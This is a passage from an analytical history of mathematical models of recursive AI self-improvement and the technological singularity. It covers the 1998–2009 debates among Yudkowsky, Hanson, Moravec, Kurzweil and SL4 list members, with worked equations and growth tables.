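Yudkowsky wanted people to judge a different argument, which he had summarised on the list and set out more fully in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). It concerns a "seed AI", a program built to improve its own code, and uses three quantities. Power is the computing hardware available to the program, efficiency is how well its code uses that hardware, and intelligence is the result of the two. A more intelligent program can write better code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence.

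The outcome depends on how much efficiency the program gains from each increase in intelligence, which Yudkowsky wrote as a slope, de/di. If the slope is nearly flat, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies out, which he called a bottleneck. The program has passed what he called the "Transcend Point" when the slope is steep enough that each improvement leads to another at least as large.

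He gave no formula for the result, but one is easy to supply. Suppose that every unit of intelligence gained leads to a further gain of m units. A first gain of one unit then grows to

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

If m is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − m). The total is 2 when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 0.9, and 100 when m = 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The same mathematics describes a nuclear chain reaction, and Yudkowsky used that language in a message of 8 September, writing that each increment of intelligence either yields enough efficiency to "sustain the reaction, or it doesn't". Steady, gradual improvement would require m to stay close to 1, which he thought unlikely. He expected long periods in which a program made no progress without help from its programmers or more hardware, interrupted by "sharp snaps" upwards.

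The argument improves on the halving series by allowing self-improvement to fail and giving the condition for failure. But it doesn't determine how fast ability rises. Suppose m is 1.01, the program starts by improving itself by 1 percent, and each round takes a month. The reaction sustains itself, but the program takes almost six years to double its ability, which is too slow to call a snap. Yudkowsky partly admitted this when he wrote that people might be able to watch the snap "in slow motion". To get a sharp rise, he needed m to be well above 1 or each round to be short, and neither follows from the claim that the reaction either sustains itself or doesn't.

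The value of m can also change gradually instead of jumping between high and low. A program may use up its easiest improvements first, in which case m falls from above 1 to below 1 and growth slows without any obvious bottleneck.

Yudkowsky guessed that the main bottleneck would be getting a program to understand program architecture well enough to design new abilities for itself. A program that can only make its existing routines faster will soon run out of things to speed up. His example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains. Once a program got past this bottleneck, Yudkowsky expected it to "go all the way".

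Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, had doubted that a human-level machine would quickly become vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right, since people are all roughly equally intelligent, perhaps because any mind gets stuck at about that level. But he replied that humans don't design their own brains. Genes lay down the architecture, and a much simpler process in the growing brain does the wiring. So even if evolution got stuck at human intelligence, it was relying on a far less capable designer than a human-level machine would be.

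He also pointed out that clumsy programming could make the eventual jump larger. Suppose the first human-level AI is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it then learns to write code as efficient as the brain's, it can do everything it did before with 1 percent of its hardware, leaving the other 99 percent free. This is one of his stronger points because the jump requires no new chips, though the program can recover the wasted hardware only once.

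### Hanson's three replies

Hanson preferred to start from experience. He wrote that, by a six-year-old's standards, people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, and that much of that intelligence is in how they organise themselves. He drew three lessons from this history, and Yudkowsky quoted them in his message of 8 September.

A smarter creature is better at making any given improvement, but it has already made the easy, valuable ones, so those that remain are harder or less valuable. This is a reason for m in the chain reaction to fall as ability rises.

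Hanson also argued that the whole world economy improves together, and that no single creature improves itself in isolation. His example of computer research in 1700 illustrates this, since a chip factory depends on thousands of other industries. If this holds for AI, the ability that matters is that of the whole economy, of which one program in one laboratory is a tiny part.

Finally, large improvements are rare. Most growth comes from accumulating many small ones, which tend to average out into a fairly smooth curve. Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI would find "a very long stream" of large, easy improvements.

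Yudkowsky answered that human history was the wrong comparison because evolution had optimised human brains, while a seed AI would optimise itself. He agreed with Hanson about human genetic evolution over the past 50,000 years, but argued that evolution had gone in jumps over longer periods, citing the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He saw a similar pattern in AI research, with a few big successes, such as neural networks and EURISKO, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". If progress was uneven without feedback, he argued, adding feedback should make it more uneven.

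This is a fair reply to the claim that growth is smooth, but a much weaker reply to the first lesson, because breakthroughs that are rare and separated by long failures are also hard to find. Yudkowsky's argument required a self-improving program to find several in quick succession, and his examples show only that each one can matter a great deal. He said very little about whether one program could do without the rest of the economy.

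In October 2000, Hanson tried to quantify the social view. He related the century-long rise in average IQ scores to the growth of population and of the world economy, which he used as measures of humanity's total thinking. If computers came to do most of that thinking and their power doubled every two years, IQ would double every 1.4 or every 4 years, depending on the measure. That would be much faster than the historical rise, but very different from a superhuman mind appearing overnight in a small laboratory.

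The estimate rests on poor data. Hanson put the rise in IQ at about 3 percent a year, while Chalmers gives the usual figure of three points a decade, or about 0.3 percent a year. With the lower rate, Hanson's method gives doubling times of roughly 10 and 27 years. What a doubled IQ would mean is also unclear, since the scores rank people against one another. Still, Hanson stated his assumptions precisely enough to be checked.

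### What remained open

By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky had disowned the halving series and nobody was defending it as a forecast. Hanson had never denied that a singularity would happen, but on 27 September he wrote that its supporters had neither made clear what it was nor offered a coherent argument for it. He gave "substantial credence" to a simpler argument from the long historical record, that the time the world economy takes to double has fallen in a few large steps and that another step could bring it down to about two years within decades.

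They still disagreed about the returns to reinvestment, and neither had a way to measure them. Greg Burch, another subscriber, suggested that this was because nobody understood intelligence well enough to quantify it. Hanson disagreed, writing that economists knew a lot about how intelligence helps economies grow and technology improve, and that perhaps people who felt a singularity was coming had not tried to express the feeling in those terms.

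Hanson suggested that the growth of the labour force limits economic growth, and that machines able to do human work would remove this limit. Growth would then depend on how fast the machines' labour became more productive, which might mean how fast hardware improved. He thought it might be worth formalising this argument in standard economic growth models, a project that he and other economists later took up. He and Yudkowsky returned to the larger dispute in 2008.

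### Later readers

Readers continued to take the series more literally than Yudkowsky did. In August 2001 Charles Hixson reread the essay, assumed that computing speed was doubling every 18 months as of March, and calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. His arithmetic was correct, since 18 months, nine months, four and a half months and so on add up to three years. But he had started the series before any AIs were doing research. "That was a metaphor, not a projection," Yudkowsky replied. He added that if human-equivalent AI did exist, the curve would probably go vertical after a couple of weeks.

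Different versions of the essay gave different dates for computers reaching human equivalence. The passage Hanson quoted in 1998 puts it around 2035. The version Papworth copied in 2005 puts it in 2021, a date Yudkowsky got by comparing computing speeds with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. That comparison covers only hardware, and the series cannot start until somebody also has the software. Papworth was unimpressed and compared the passage to an old joke that Elvis impersonators were multiplying so fast that they would make up a third of humanity by 2019.

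Academics took the argument more seriously. Chalmers recalls that he first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, along with the idea of combining an explosion in speed with one in intelligence. His 2010 paper brought both to academic philosophers. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter quotes the short version in full as a succinct statement of "Solomonoff's law", and calls the argument based on that law the most compelling one for a singularity. He also notes that physics raises severe barriers to infinite computation in finite time.

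The essay also influenced the programmer George Hotz, who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. In July 2023 he put the May 2001 version on a list of five links that had shaped how he thinks.

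## Moravec and Kurzweil on knowledge and computing power, 1997 to 2003

In the halving series, faster computers lead directly to even faster ones. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added an intermediate step in which computers increase knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge leads to faster ones. From 1997 to 2003 he wrote several versions of this loop and discussed them with Vinge and with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading and speech-recognition machines who became the best-known forecaster of a technological singularity. Kurzweil's website published their correspondence in 2003. Moravec kept finding infinities where he had expected ordinary growth, while Kurzweil preferred equations that stayed finite.

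Moravec's first attempt, in 1997, was

V = exp(V·t)

where V is computer speed and exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Under an ordinary Moore's law V = exp(t), if one unit of time is how long speed takes to grow 2.7-fold. When speed doubles every two years, that unit is 2.9 years. Putting V into the exponent as well makes progress faster when computers are faster.

The formula, which Moravec abandoned, soon breaks down. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives t = ln(V)/V, which rises until V reaches 2.7 and then falls. V therefore climbs to 2.7 after 0.37 time units, about 13 months, and the equation has no solution for any later time. This happens because the formula multiplies the present speed by all the time since the start, as if today's computers had been at work from the beginning.

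### Three ways to produce knowledge

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started again with two quantities, computer speed V and "world knowledge" W. He assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

How computing power grows depends on who produces the knowledge. In "the old days", a constant number of people added to knowledge at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

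If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). Dividing both sides by exp(W) and integrating gives

W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

Here t is negative and rises to zero, where Moravec found "a glorious singularity". In this case dV/dt = V², the same equation that underlies Yudkowsky's series.

Moravec considered a third case the most realistic. People keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

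V = 1 / (exp(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0, exp(−t) is so large that subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, and V grows like the ordinary exponential exp(t). Near t = 0, V is close to −1/t. The table converts t to years by assuming that people working alone would double computer speed every two years.

| Computers' research output relative to people's | Growth rate relative to people alone | Time left before infinity |
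|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 times | 13.3 years |
| 10 percent | 1.1 times | 6.9 years |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | 11 times | 14 weeks |
| 100 times | 101 times | 10 days |

When computers contribute 1 percent as much as people, progress is 1 percent faster than before, which nobody would notice. By the time they contribute as much as people, exactly one ordinary doubling time remains before the singularity.

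### Does knowledge multiply?

All three results depend on V = exp(W), and Kurzweil objected that more knowledge need not multiply computing power. Moravec replied that he had been thinking of independent innovations. A better sorting method might halve the computation a job needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computing out of the same number of logic gates, and a new circuit technology might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as good, and each further idea of this kind would double it again.

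But he admitted that the assumption was "surely too optimistic". Much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, so the gains don't multiply. A program that switches to a better sorting method stops using the old one. Searching a growing store of knowledge may also take more and more computing.

Moravec then weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the infinity would go away. It remained with V = exp(√W), and with the fourth root of W instead of the square root. If computers do all the research and W starts at zero, the infinity arrives after 1 time unit with the original formula, 2 with the square root and 24 with the fourth root. It disappeared when he made speed proportional to knowledge (V = W), which gave only exponential growth.

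He was surprised to find that V = W² was already enough for a singularity. If the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge (W), the world's total computing power (V) is proportional to W². With people still contributing, dW/dt = 1 + W². The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

The infinity in this version comes from two modest effects acting together, better computers and more of them, with no innovation multiplying the effect of any other. Solomonoff's 1985 model combined the same two effects. Total computing power here eventually grows with an exponent of 1.5, as computing power per dollar does in his model.

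The equation reached the Extropians list in November 1999. Hal Finney (1999), a programmer known for his work on encryption, had recently presented similar mathematics there. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because diminishing returns would set in and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Billy Brown (1999) replied that no hard limits were in sight, and that automation was replacing human coordination with more efficient software.

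Hanson's more serious objection was that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research" into growth. He wrote that the equations that best explained past growth were the best guide to the future. Economists usually multiply several inputs together, each raised to a power below 1. Adding more of any single input then brings diminishing returns, but increasing all the inputs together brings increasing returns if the powers add up to more than 1.

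Hanson's method shows how quickly returns must diminish to prevent an explosion. Suppose the power of each computer grows as W^a and the number of computers as W^b, where W is knowledge. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to W^(a + b). If diminishing returns cut both a and b from 1 to 0.6, the total is 1.2 and knowledge still becomes infinite in a finite time. If they cut both to 0.4, the total is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Finney was probably right that returns would diminish, but neither he nor Brown gave a figure for how quickly.

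### Between exponential growth and infinity

In 1999 Moravec could not solve his equations for the territory between V = W and V = W², and joked that it must contain "non-computably rapid growth". He made progress in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) by leaving out the human researchers and tracking a single quantity, x, which starts at 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

This is the general growth equation with k = 1 and an exponent of 1 + 1/n. Its solution is

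x = (n / (n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n, as the general formula 1/(k(p − 1)) predicts. As n increases, the exponent gets closer to 1 and the singularity "recedes farther and farther into the future, but never actually goes away".

Halfway to the time when x becomes infinite, x equals 2^n. With an exponent of 1.01, n is 100, so x has doubled 100 times by then.

Next, Moravec tried a function that grows faster than x but more slowly than any power of x above 1:

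dx/dt = x·(1 + log x)

To solve it, let y = log x. Then dy/dt = (dx/dt)/x = 1 + y, so y = exp(t) − 1 and

x = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. The value of x eventually passes every finite number but never becomes infinite.

The doubling times explain the difference. After k doublings, log x is 0.693k, so x grows at a relative rate of 1 + 0.693k and the next doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take forever. If the logarithmic factor is squared, the doubling times shrink like 1/k² instead, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. For dx/dt = x·(1 + log x)², Moravec's solution is x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Any power above 1 on the logarithmic factor also makes x infinite in a finite time.

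Multiplying x·(1 + log x) by another factor, built from the logarithm of the logarithm, gives a triple exponential, which still doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Each further factor of this kind adds another exponential. In each case, raising the last factor to a power slightly above 1 makes growth reach infinity in finite time. Moravec wondered what the limit of this endless product might be, a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

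The product as he wrote it has no finite limit for any x above 1, because the kth factor is roughly 1 + 2/k and infinitely many factors of that size multiply to infinity. One fix is to use plain logarithms and stop multiplying when the next one would be below 1. Then x is always finite, though it reaches 2.7 after one time unit, 15 after two, 3.8 million after three and a number with more than 1.6 million digits after four.

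The range of equations between exponential growth and blow-up, which Ord examined again in 2026, is very narrow. But equations in this range can describe faster growth than some equations that end in a singularity. The table compares three of the curves, all starting from x = 1.

| Time units | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x^1.1 | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 |
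| 3 | 20 | 35 | 190 million |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | 10^64 |
| 10 | 22,000 | infinite | about 10^9,565 |

The middle curve goes to infinity at t = 10, but it overtakes the right-hand curve, which never goes to infinity, only in the last 10^−955 of a time unit before then. The presence of a singularity is therefore very weak evidence of how fast anything grows beforehand.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

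Kurzweil did much to popularize the word "singularity", but he used it to mean a "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" in which growth rates stay finite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This measure had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He wanted a model to reproduce this acceleration.

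He started with two assumptions. Computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Kurzweil called the first assumption conservative and gave the same reason as Moravec, that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Together the two equations produce ordinary exponential growth at the constant rate c₁·c₂, with no acceleration. He therefore added N, the amount spent on computing, and assumed that it grew exponentially:

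N = c₃·exp(c₄·t)

dW/dt = c₂·N·V

Replacing V with c₁·W and dividing by W gives

(dW/dt)/W = c₁·c₂·c₃·exp(c₄·t)

The left side is the derivative of ln W. Integrating both sides and undoing the logarithm produces the double exponential:

W = W₀·exp((c₁·c₂·c₃/c₄)·exp(c₄·t))

This solution appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The 2001 essay instead gives a constant raised to a multiple of t, all raised to another multiple of t. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so that formula reduces to exp(C·t²). Its growth rate rises linearly, while that of a true double exponential rises exponentially. Sandberg repeats the t² version in his review and also calls it a double exponential.

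The corrected model still fits Kurzweil's data for the wrong reason. The curve he drew through the twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve is a real double exponential, and its growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to N, the spending on computing, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold, or 1.2 percent a year. Spending actually rose from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year, by Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. Most of the extra money evidently did not speed up progress, but the model has no term for diminishing returns.

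Kurzweil assumes that spending on computers, N, grows on a fixed schedule regardless of knowledge, W. Sandberg asks why spending should not rise with knowledge, since better technology makes the economy richer and computers more worth buying. If N is proportional to W^b, the equation becomes dW/dt = constant × W^(1+b), and W reaches infinity in a finite time for any b above zero. This holds even for b = 0.1, when each doubling of knowledge raises spending by only 7 percent.

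Sandberg slightly overstates his criticism when he says that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a singularity. If spending rises only with the logarithm of knowledge, growth stays in Moravec's narrow zone and never becomes infinite. But Kurzweil's description supports the criticism. He wrote that as computing becomes more cost-effective, "greater resources are deployed toward the further progress of that process". This is feedback from knowledge (W) to spending (N), which he left out of his equation for N.

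The fixed schedule is a reasonable simplification while computing is a small part of the economy and spending on it depends mainly on other things. It is least reasonable when computers do most of the world's thinking, which is the period Kurzweil most wanted to describe.

### Chess and networks

Kurzweil also argued that the feedback should contain a logarithm, and one of his examples was chess. A program chooses a move by examining the positions that could follow. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each additional move multiplies the work but improves play by a roughly constant amount, so playing strength grows with the logarithm of computing power.

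Later evidence supports him. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players. The figure for the board game Go was 246. Weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration showed the same pattern, with exponential increases in computing producing steady gains. Some of the chess gain probably came from software improvements over the same decades. The paper cites a finding that a modern program could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 processor.

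The effect on the loop depends on how knowledge affects computer speed. Replacing speed with its logarithm in Moravec's 1999 equations gives dW/dt = 1 + log V. If knowledge still multiplies speed, log V equals W, and dW/dt = 1 + W. Knowledge then grows exponentially and speed grows as a double exponential, which is the curve Kurzweil wanted. But if speed is only proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil assumed, then dW/dt = 1 + log W. Knowledge then grows only a little faster than a straight line, and there is no explosion. The chess argument therefore supports a double exponential only if innovations multiply speed, an assumption Kurzweil had questioned. It also assumes that the Elo scale is the right measure of playing strength, and a different measure would give a different curve.

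Kurzweil's other example was the value of a network. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed that a network of n users is worth n², because the number of possible connections grows as n². Kurzweil thought this was too high. If the internet doubled in size, he wrote, it would become more valuable to him but not twice as valuable. He put a network's value to each user at log n, which makes the whole network worth n·log n.

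Kurzweil did not show where the logarithm comes from, but a simple assumption produces one. Suppose a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value of n contacts, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, is close to the logarithm of n.

Applying the idea to knowledge, Kurzweil wrote

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

This is Moravec's equation x(1 + log x) with different letters. Kurzweil gives the solution as exp(exp(t)), leaving out Moravec's −1, but the curve has the same shape.

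With Metcalfe's rule, the extra term would be W² and the infinity would return, so whether the model has a singularity depends on a disputed question about the value of networks. The essay *Metcalfe's Law* on gwern.net argues that Metcalfe was closer to the truth, citing evidence that companies such as Facebook and Tencent became much more valuable as they grew. But a social network's value to its owner, like Kurzweil's estimate of the internet's value to its users, is weak evidence of how fast researchers make discoveries. Using either as evidence would require showing that ideas combine in the way that customers do.

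### Infinite knowledge and the historical record

Kurzweil rejected the faster curves mainly on physical grounds. He knew that "even the modest" dW/dt = W² leads to a singularity, and he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy".

The same argument counts against Kurzweil's own curve. Sandberg puts the limit on information in a system of one kilogram and one metre at around 10^43 bits. If x = 1 stands for one bit, Kurzweil's double exponential passes that limit after 4.6 time units, while the hyperbolic curve with an exponent of 1.1 doesn't reach it until just before t = 10. Both equations must therefore fail at some point, and the double exponential fails first even though it has no singularity. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) make a related point in *The singularity as a phase transition*, arguing that Kurzweil dismissed hyperbolic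 growth only because he took the infinity literally.

Kurzweil thought past trends matched a double exponential, but he and Moravec agreed that the historical data could not show which curve was right. As long as people do nearly all the research, the feedback from computers is too weak to see, and every version looks much like an ordinary exponential. Moravec noted that even his computers-only curve "might be mistaken for exponential" about one time unit before it reaches infinity.

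In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six measures of progress in storing, sending and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six had improved faster than a plain exponential. The team compared three curves: a hyperbolic curve, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. After allowing for the number of adjustable constants, the double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic curve on four of the six measures, but the differences were too small for a firm ranking. The three curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely after it.

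Computing power per dollar has since grown more slowly than Kurzweil's accelerating curve predicted. The curve he fitted implies a doubling time of eleven months by 2025, but the recent doubling time for AI chips is about 20 months. The curve also predicts that $1,000 would buy 5 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2025. At the average price of AI chips late that year, it bought about 10^14, several hundred times less.

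## The SL4 list asks for explicit models, 2008 and 2009

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about the shape of the curve, but both assumed that machines could take over the work of improving machines. On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his data-compression software, asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone could demonstrate this, even in a toy world. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) asked for a simulation in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent. The agents must judge for themselves whether a change is an improvement.

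This excluded genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a population of programs and keep those that score best on a test. The programmer writes the test, so the programs need no way of identifying improvements themselves. Mahoney also excluded agents that get advice from outside. He asked why anyone should believe that people were about to build a superhuman agent if nobody could build even a simple one that met these conditions.

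SL4's subscribers had discussed self-improvement for years, mostly in words. In February 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told the list that a mathematical treatment was possible and that he might attempt one "next month". In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an improver of fixed power works on a growing store of material, as human brains do on culture. In the strong kind, the improver itself gets better. He thought the weak kind had been roughly exponential, but that the strong kind might be slower than that at first and faster later. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, answered a list of doubts about exponential progress, again without an equation.

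### Agents that judge their own offspring

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked on AI safety at Oxford, offered some "dumb models" and admitted that people are far smarter than anything in them. In one model discussed on the list, agents start with an artificial handicap and improve by removing it. Mahoney objected that the agents would have to recognise that their offspring lacked the handicap. The agents could also never exceed the level they had before the handicap.

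Mahoney suggested using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the two prime factors of a large number. An agent can check a proposed answer by multiplying, even if it could never have found the factors itself. This weakens one of his own arguments against self-improvement, which was that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent would already be as intelligent.

He also imagined an agent making a randomly modified copy of itself and playing chess against it, with the loser dying. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. But a modified copy might cheat, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Improvement would also stop if the agents solved chess.

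Harder and harder puzzles would avoid that ceiling, but Mahoney replied that "there are no provably hard problems", and that people only believe a puzzle is hard because many have failed to solve it. He was right about the quickly checked puzzles he had in mind, but mathematicians have proved that playing chess perfectly takes exponentially more computing as the board grows. The duelling agents could therefore move to a bigger board.

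His last objection was that random changes usually make a program worse, and that a duel might not detect this reliably enough. Suppose one copy in a hundred is better than its parent, the rest are worse, and the better player wins 90 percent of games. In a hundred duels, about one better copy and ten worse ones will replace their parents, so the population gets worse. But if each duel is a match of five games, the weaker player wins less than 1 percent of the time, and slightly more better copies than worse ones replace their parents. Longer matches therefore solve the problem of noise, but they don't ensure that a game measures intelligence, which is the harder part of Mahoney's question.

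### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

Mahoney had also listed a mathematical argument against self-improvement, based on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. If one machine builds another, the first is a program for producing the second, so the second apparently can't be more complex.

Peter de Blanc, another subscriber, posted a counterexample on 22 June. In it, a machine copies itself and raises a model number in the copy by one, and each copy does the same. The chain never ends, and every machine in it is different. Machine 1 has some complexity K. There are only finitely many programs of length K or less, so some machine in the chain must have a complexity above K. If machine N is the first of these, then machine N − 1 has a complexity of K or less and builds a machine more complex than itself.

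McCabe agreed and cited the correct theorem, that the complexity of an output can't exceed the combined complexity of the program and its input plus a small constant. De Blanc's machine uses the constant but gains very little from it. Anyone who has machine 1 can reproduce machine n by running the chain and counting, so the only extra information needed is the number n. Writing a number as large as a million takes about 20 bits.

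Mahoney later made this bound part of a formal theory, which Yampolskiy (2015) summarises in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In this theory, the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

That is true only of a system sealed off from the world, and it has little bearing on ability. McCabe gave the example of a billion PCs, which are hardly more complex than one PC but can do far more thinking. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity*, a LessWrong post about a later revival of the argument, made the same point with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. Its code is almost identical whether it has played one game or 10^20, but it is much better at Go after 10^20. Complexity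 does not measure how long a program needs to run, and saving time is a large part of the purpose of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky added in *Complexity and Intelligence* that feeding a machine random bits raises its complexity without teaching it anything. He also mocked the idea that a builder must already be as smart as what it builds, comparing it to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

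The argument does show that some facts have to come from observation. If someone flips a coin in secret, a machine cannot learn how it landed just by improving itself. But real machines can observe the world, and the growth equations describe speed or ability, which the theorem does not limit.

In September 2008 Mahoney announced that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program, along with a draft definition of recursive self-improvement. In the version Yampolskiy describes, recursive self-improvement is an endless series of programs, each of which writes the next and does better than the one before at a fixed goal. This definition is easy to satisfy. For example, if the goal is to print large numbers, de Blanc's machine meets the definition as long as it prints its model number multiplied by its running time.

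A subscriber, Denis, objected that a program rewriting itself is no different from a program changing its data. Mahoney conceded that his definition could not separate the two and tried listing examples instead. He counted books on how to write books and the use of computers to design faster computers as self-improvement. He excluded machine learning, education and economic development because they use outside information or serve goals that differ from the participants' own. By this standard, the chip-design tools Kitchen had described in 1996 were self-improvement, but the growing world economy Hanson had in mind was not.

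People still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) reports that some use the term for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models, while others use it only when that feedback is strong.

### Hines's six equations

On 4 February 2009, Johnicholas Hines proposed writing the competing ideas as equations so that people could ask one another, "Are you using THIS mental model?" Hines (2009) gave six in *simplistic models of capability growth*. None addresses Mahoney's question, because each assumes how much improvement a given amount of capability produces.

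In the table, c is the system's capability, starting at c₀. E is the yearly progress human engineers make, which Hines wrote as their effort multiplied by capability growth per unit of effort. The constant k sets the pace of self-improvement. The solutions apply when effort stays constant.

| Model | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | dc/dt = E | c = c₀ + E·t |
| Self-improvement | dc/dt = k·c | c = c₀·exp(k·t) |
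| Diminishing returns | dc/dt = k/c | c = √(c₀² + 2k·t) |
| Engineer and system | dc/dt = E + k·c | c = (c₀ + E/k)·exp(k·t) − E/k |
| Threshold | dc/dt = E, plus k·c once c passes the threshold | a straight line, then the engineer-and-system curve |
| Fixed part | c = 1/(1/n + 1/m), dm/dt = k·c | ln(m/m₀) + (m − m₀)/n = k·t |

Hines told a short story for each of the first four:

- **Engineer alone:** An engineer works on her system every day, and it gradually becomes more capable.
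- **Self-improvement:** A system tries to improve itself and gets "faster and faster" at it. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- **Diminishing returns:** The system improves itself, but each increment takes longer. In this equation every doubling takes four times as long as the one before.
- **Engineer and system:** The two work together until the system's own improvements eclipse hers. This happens once c passes E/k.

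He gave no such story for the threshold model and only remarked on who used it. He introduced the fixed-part model by explaining how its two parts fit together.

None of the six reaches infinity in finite time. In each, the growth rate is at most a constant plus a multiple of c, so c grows no faster than exponentially. The highest growth exponent on Hines's list is 1, while the halving series and Moravec's computers-only model both have an exponent of 2.

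Hines hoped that others would reply with countermodels "in a comparably concrete and specific format". An equation with an exponent above 1 would have been an obvious choice, but no reply has turned up in the list's public archive. He also pointed out that all six models treat capability as a single number, although a system might be good at chess and bad at learning how to learn.

### The threshold model

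Hines thought most rhetoric about artificial general intelligence (AGI) used the threshold model. In this model, engineers improve the system at a steady pace, and the system contributes nothing until it is capable enough to work on itself.

Suppose the engineers add 1 unit a year, the threshold is 10, and above it the system improves itself at a rate of 0.5 a year. Starting from zero, it takes 10 years to reach the threshold. At that moment the growth rate jumps from 1 unit a year to 6, because self-improvement adds 0.5 × 10 = 5. After a further t years, capability is

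c = 12·exp(0.5·t) − 2

which reaches 1,000 after about 8.9 years. The next table compares this with the engineer-and-system model, using the same numbers but no threshold.

| Years | Engineer alone | Engineer and system | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 295 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 3,600 | 144 |
| 20 | 20 | 44,000 | 1,800 |

For the first ten years, the threshold model predicts the same progress as an engineer working alone. Someone watching the system in year nine could not tell whether the threshold was at 10 or at 100, or whether there was one at all. Slow past progress is therefore not evidence against the model, but past data cannot support it either, so anyone who believes in a threshold needs some other reason to say where it is.

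A threshold also does not speed up growth. With or without one, the system takes the same 8.9 years to go from 10 to 1,000. For that hundredfold gain to take 100 hours, the length of Vinge's hard takeoff, capability would have to double about every 15 hours instead of every year or so. A higher exponent would also make growth faster. If self-improvement still adds 5 units a year at the threshold but grows with the square of capability, the system passes 1,000 in less than two years and reaches infinity soon afterwards.

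Hines was right that thresholds were common in the rhetoric. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on a "critical size" above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on a "threshold" after which "the world will not be the same". Yudkowsky's Transcend Point is another example, but Hines's equation captures only the threshold and not the growth Yudkowsky expected after it, which was much faster than steady exponential growth.

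The assumption that the system contributes nothing below the threshold is hard to defend if taken literally. The chip-design tools of the 1990s, for example, fit the engineer-and-system model better. But that model adds the system's contribution to the engineer's, and the result is very different if the work has to pass through both.

### The part that cannot change

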